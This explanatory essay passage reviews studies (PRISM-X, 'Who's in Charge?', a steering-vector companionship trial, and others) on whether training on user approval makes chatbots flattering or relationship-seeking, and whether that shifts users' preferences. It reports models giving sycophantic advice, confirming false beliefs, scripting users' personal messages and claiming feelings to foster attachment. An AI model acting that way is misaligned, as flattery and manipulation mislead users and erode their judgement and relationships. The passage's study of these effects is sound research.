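*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's ratings reward flattery. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 models. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person. In 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original Llama, and one whose instructions included a description of the participant.

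Participants rated the version trained on everybody's ratings 4.3 points higher than the original model on a scale of 0 to 100, and the individually adapted version 5.8 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what people in general approve of.

An AI grader then scored the style of the conversations from 1 to 10. The table compares the two versions trained on ratings with the two models that weren't. The second column of figures adjusts for the length of the answers, since people also preferred longer ones. The last column is the product of the first two.

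| Trait | Increase after training on ratings | Rating points that went with each extra point of the trait | Rough contribution to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These are associations, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people rewarded useful detail about twice as much as flattery. Training on ratings brings some of both, so a developer who stopped using them to avoid flattery would also lose the larger gain in useful detail.

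Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which also learn from many signals besides ratings. In a comparison by Cheng and others, published this year and described in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. In follow-up experiments, people who received such advice became less inclined to be considerate in their conflicts with others. If Ana had quarrelled with her sister, a model that took her side could please her and make a reconciliation less likely.

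### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for exploitation in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used an AI classifier, whose ratings they had compared with human ones, to search for conversations that could weaken a person's own judgement. These included conversations where Claude confirmed a false belief, and ones where someone let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or let it write messages or make decisions that ought to have expressed their own values.

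Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. That would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people repeatedly asked what to say to a partner, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. Some of those who sent such messages immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

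The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of weakening someone's judgement received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave lower ratings when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. Training on these ratings would therefore reward many conversations before anybody knew how the advice had turned out.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On invented requests, it still sometimes scored the response more likely to weaken the user's judgement higher than the alternative.

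The high ratings also have a more innocent explanation. People who ask for a finished message are likely to be pleased to get one, and people often have good reasons to defer to others, such as doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Their classifier mostly measured risk. It detected signs that users had actually adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had done something they regretted in 0.018%.

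The study found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that wasn't really their own. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because people whose values had shifted might not notice, or might not come back to tell the chatbot. A single conversation also doesn't show what someone wanted a month earlier. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated, but the kinds of people giving ratings may also have changed.

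### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

To find out whether a model changes people, researchers need to assign them to different models at random and follow them over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,534 adults in the UK. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

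Instead of training their model on approval, the researchers took Llama-3.1-70B and learned a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model seek a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model warm and humorous, and it would claim to have feelings and experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1, and one of two topics, their emotional life or UK politics. They also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

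The table compares relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding settings among people who used a model for the month. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero | The ratings stayed about the same |
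| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | It rose in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 | It fell in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | The difference allows for what people had said at the start |

Engagement with the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session, while engagement with the formal ones rose by 0.19, so the relationship-seeking models' lead shrank. Developers who compared the two after one session would have overestimated the lead at the end of the month by a factor of nearly three.

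The researchers mainly measured attachment by sadness at the end of each week, which rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so part of it may have been a reaction to that loss rather than attachment that had been growing all month.

In total, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from a model even as they came to like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this would affect one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one for every 11 when people also talked about their emotional lives. The researchers see this as a possible sign of dependence, since addicted people can also keep wanting something they enjoy less.

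At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This is a useful check because it records what people did rather than what they said. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the relationship-avoiding ones. People who had used a model for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had used one once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to these groups.

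None of this came with a measurable gain in wellbeing. Compared with the formal models, the relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which included loneliness, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A large benefit or harm to the average participant is therefore unlikely. People felt slightly better just after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a formal one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

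The increased interest in AI companionship is the nearest thing in the study to a changed preference. A single session had no detectable effect on this interest a month later, which suggests that repeated use matters. But the people who used a model for a month were asked about their interest in their final session, on the day they lost access to the model. Nobody asked them again after a month without it, so their interest could have faded.

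Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when the AI's relationship-seeking was set to around half strength, and people found full strength somewhat off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already moving towards the level that people found most appealing.

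### What Ana would have got from it

Ana asked to stop being lonely. If her developers had given her one session with each kind of model and kept the one she found more engaging, they would, on average, have chosen the relationship-seeking one. They would probably have made the same choice if they had asked her again after twenty sessions, since that model was still 4 points ahead. Neither test would have measured whether she was less lonely.

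If she responded like the average participant, she would end the month about as lonely as she would have been with the formal model, and somewhat more interested in companionship from an AI. Her wish for companionship would have shifted a little towards AI, which hadn't given her what she asked for. The shift would also make it easier for a business that sells AI companions to please her, even if nobody there had planned it.

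Unlike Ana, the participants were paid members of the general public who had not asked for help with loneliness. An average of zero can also include people who gained and people who lost. The model offered only conversation, and didn't look for a choir or remind anyone to call their sister. The study is therefore good evidence about having an AI as company, but weak evidence about an AI that tries to find its user human company.

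### Five days of advice about other people

Conversations explicitly about human relationships might do more for someone like Ana. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group used a model with a memory of the earlier days' conversations, another used a model given a description of each person based on a questionnaire, and a third used a model with no information about them.

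Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. People in all three groups felt closer to the model with each session, by 0.19 standard deviations. The two groups with a personalised model felt no closer on average than the third, with differences of only 0.03 and 0.08. The personalised models also didn't make people accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions in a later test. Kirk and colleagues had also found that memory had few effects, although people in both studies noticed when the model knew about them.

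The results on human advice are more worrying for Ana. After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The questionnaire group showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file of facts may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this. People also became more accepting of friendship with chatbots.

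Every group used an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about difficult relationships for five days. It also ended on the fifth day. The paper mentions a longer experiment by Ibrahim and others, in which people who used sycophantic models became less satisfied with their human relationships.

### Ten minutes of thinking aloud

Even a model that avoids giving advice can influence which values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants completed a standard questionnaire about their values.

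For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text, produced with help from three models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to duties and concern for others. Compared with the readers, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. Most of this came from rating their own success and status as more important, but their ratings of concern for others hardly changed. How much they liked the model did not predict how far they moved.

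The shift had disappeared by the next task. After the third dilemma, which everyone answered without an AI, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The whole session usually took about half an hour. The study could have been too small to detect small lasting effects, but the original shift clearly hadn't persisted in full.

Even a brief shift could matter if someone makes a decision during it. Ana could accept a job abroad after such a conversation and still have the job when her usual priorities returned. But the participants were advising strangers, and they might have been harder or easier to influence if they were making decisions about their own lives. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think may explain part of the difference.

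Nobody had trained these models to shift values in this direction, and deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which people chatted for five minutes with a model instructed to change their moral judgements. The effects lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The two experiments measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

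### What people said they wanted two years earlier

If chatbots were rapidly changing what people want, their preferences about AI itself might be among the first to change. *PRISM-X* has some evidence on this from participants who had described in 2023, in their own words, how they wanted an AI to behave. By 2025, the share of them who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When the researchers showed them their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

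This counts against a large and rapid change, but less strongly than the 92% suggests, because participants may have defended the old text simply because they saw it as their own, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. Nearly half of them edited the old text when given the chance, though usually only slightly. A better test would have asked participants to write a new description before seeing the old one.

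The share who wanted personalised guidance from an AI did rise, from 42% to 50%. Using chatbots may have made people want this guidance, or they may have learned what chatbots could do. The study can't be used to separate these explanations because it had no comparable group who hadn't used AI in those two years.

*PRISM-X* also compared real people with simulated users like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4o played the participants and held the conversations itself, it ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall. But it picked a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulated users rewarded flattery about as much as real people did, but they valued relationship-seeking less. Simulations may therefore be reasonable for finding out what earns high ratings on average, but much worse for predicting what would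 sway a particular person.

### Telling a changed preference from a passing mood

No study so far has trained a model on approval, randomly assigned people to use it, and checked whether their wants stayed different after they stopped. To do this, researchers could train one version of a model on users' immediate approval and another, for the same amount of training, on something else, such as factual accuracy. For three months, one group would use the first version, another would use the second, and a third would use no chatbot. Everyone would then spend three months without one.

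The researchers would ask people what they wanted before the trial, on its last day, and several times in the following months, recording their mood each time. A difference that disappeared within days would suggest that mood, or the approaching loss of the model, had caused it. To measure the effect of mood alone, they could show people outside the trial a film that puts them in a similar mood, then ask them the same questions. If the film changed the answers as much as the chatbot did, mood could explain the chatbot's effect without any change in preferences.

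People sometimes make up their preferences on the spot, so questionnaires are not enough. The researchers could also offer real choices, such as between a voucher for dinner with a friend and a month with an AI companion of the same price. They would need to check people's beliefs too, because someone might choose the AI after it had convinced them that their friends found them dull. If they chose the dinner once they learned that this was false, the AI had changed a belief. If they chose the AI while wishing they didn't want to, they had probably acquired a habit that conflicts with their meta-preferences.

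Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each of three groups, or about 4,700 in total, to stay to the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. About 115 people per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the smallest one that Rahman and colleagues found immediately after a conversation, but any effect that lasted three months would probably be smaller.

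Researchers also shouldn't knowingly give people a model that encourages them to take drugs. They could use mild flattery and let participants stop at any time, as Kirk and colleagues did with their relationship-seeking models. If people who had used the approval-trained version still chose the AI over dinner three months after losing access to it, and their mood and beliefs were the same as everyone else's, a passing mood could not explain the choice.
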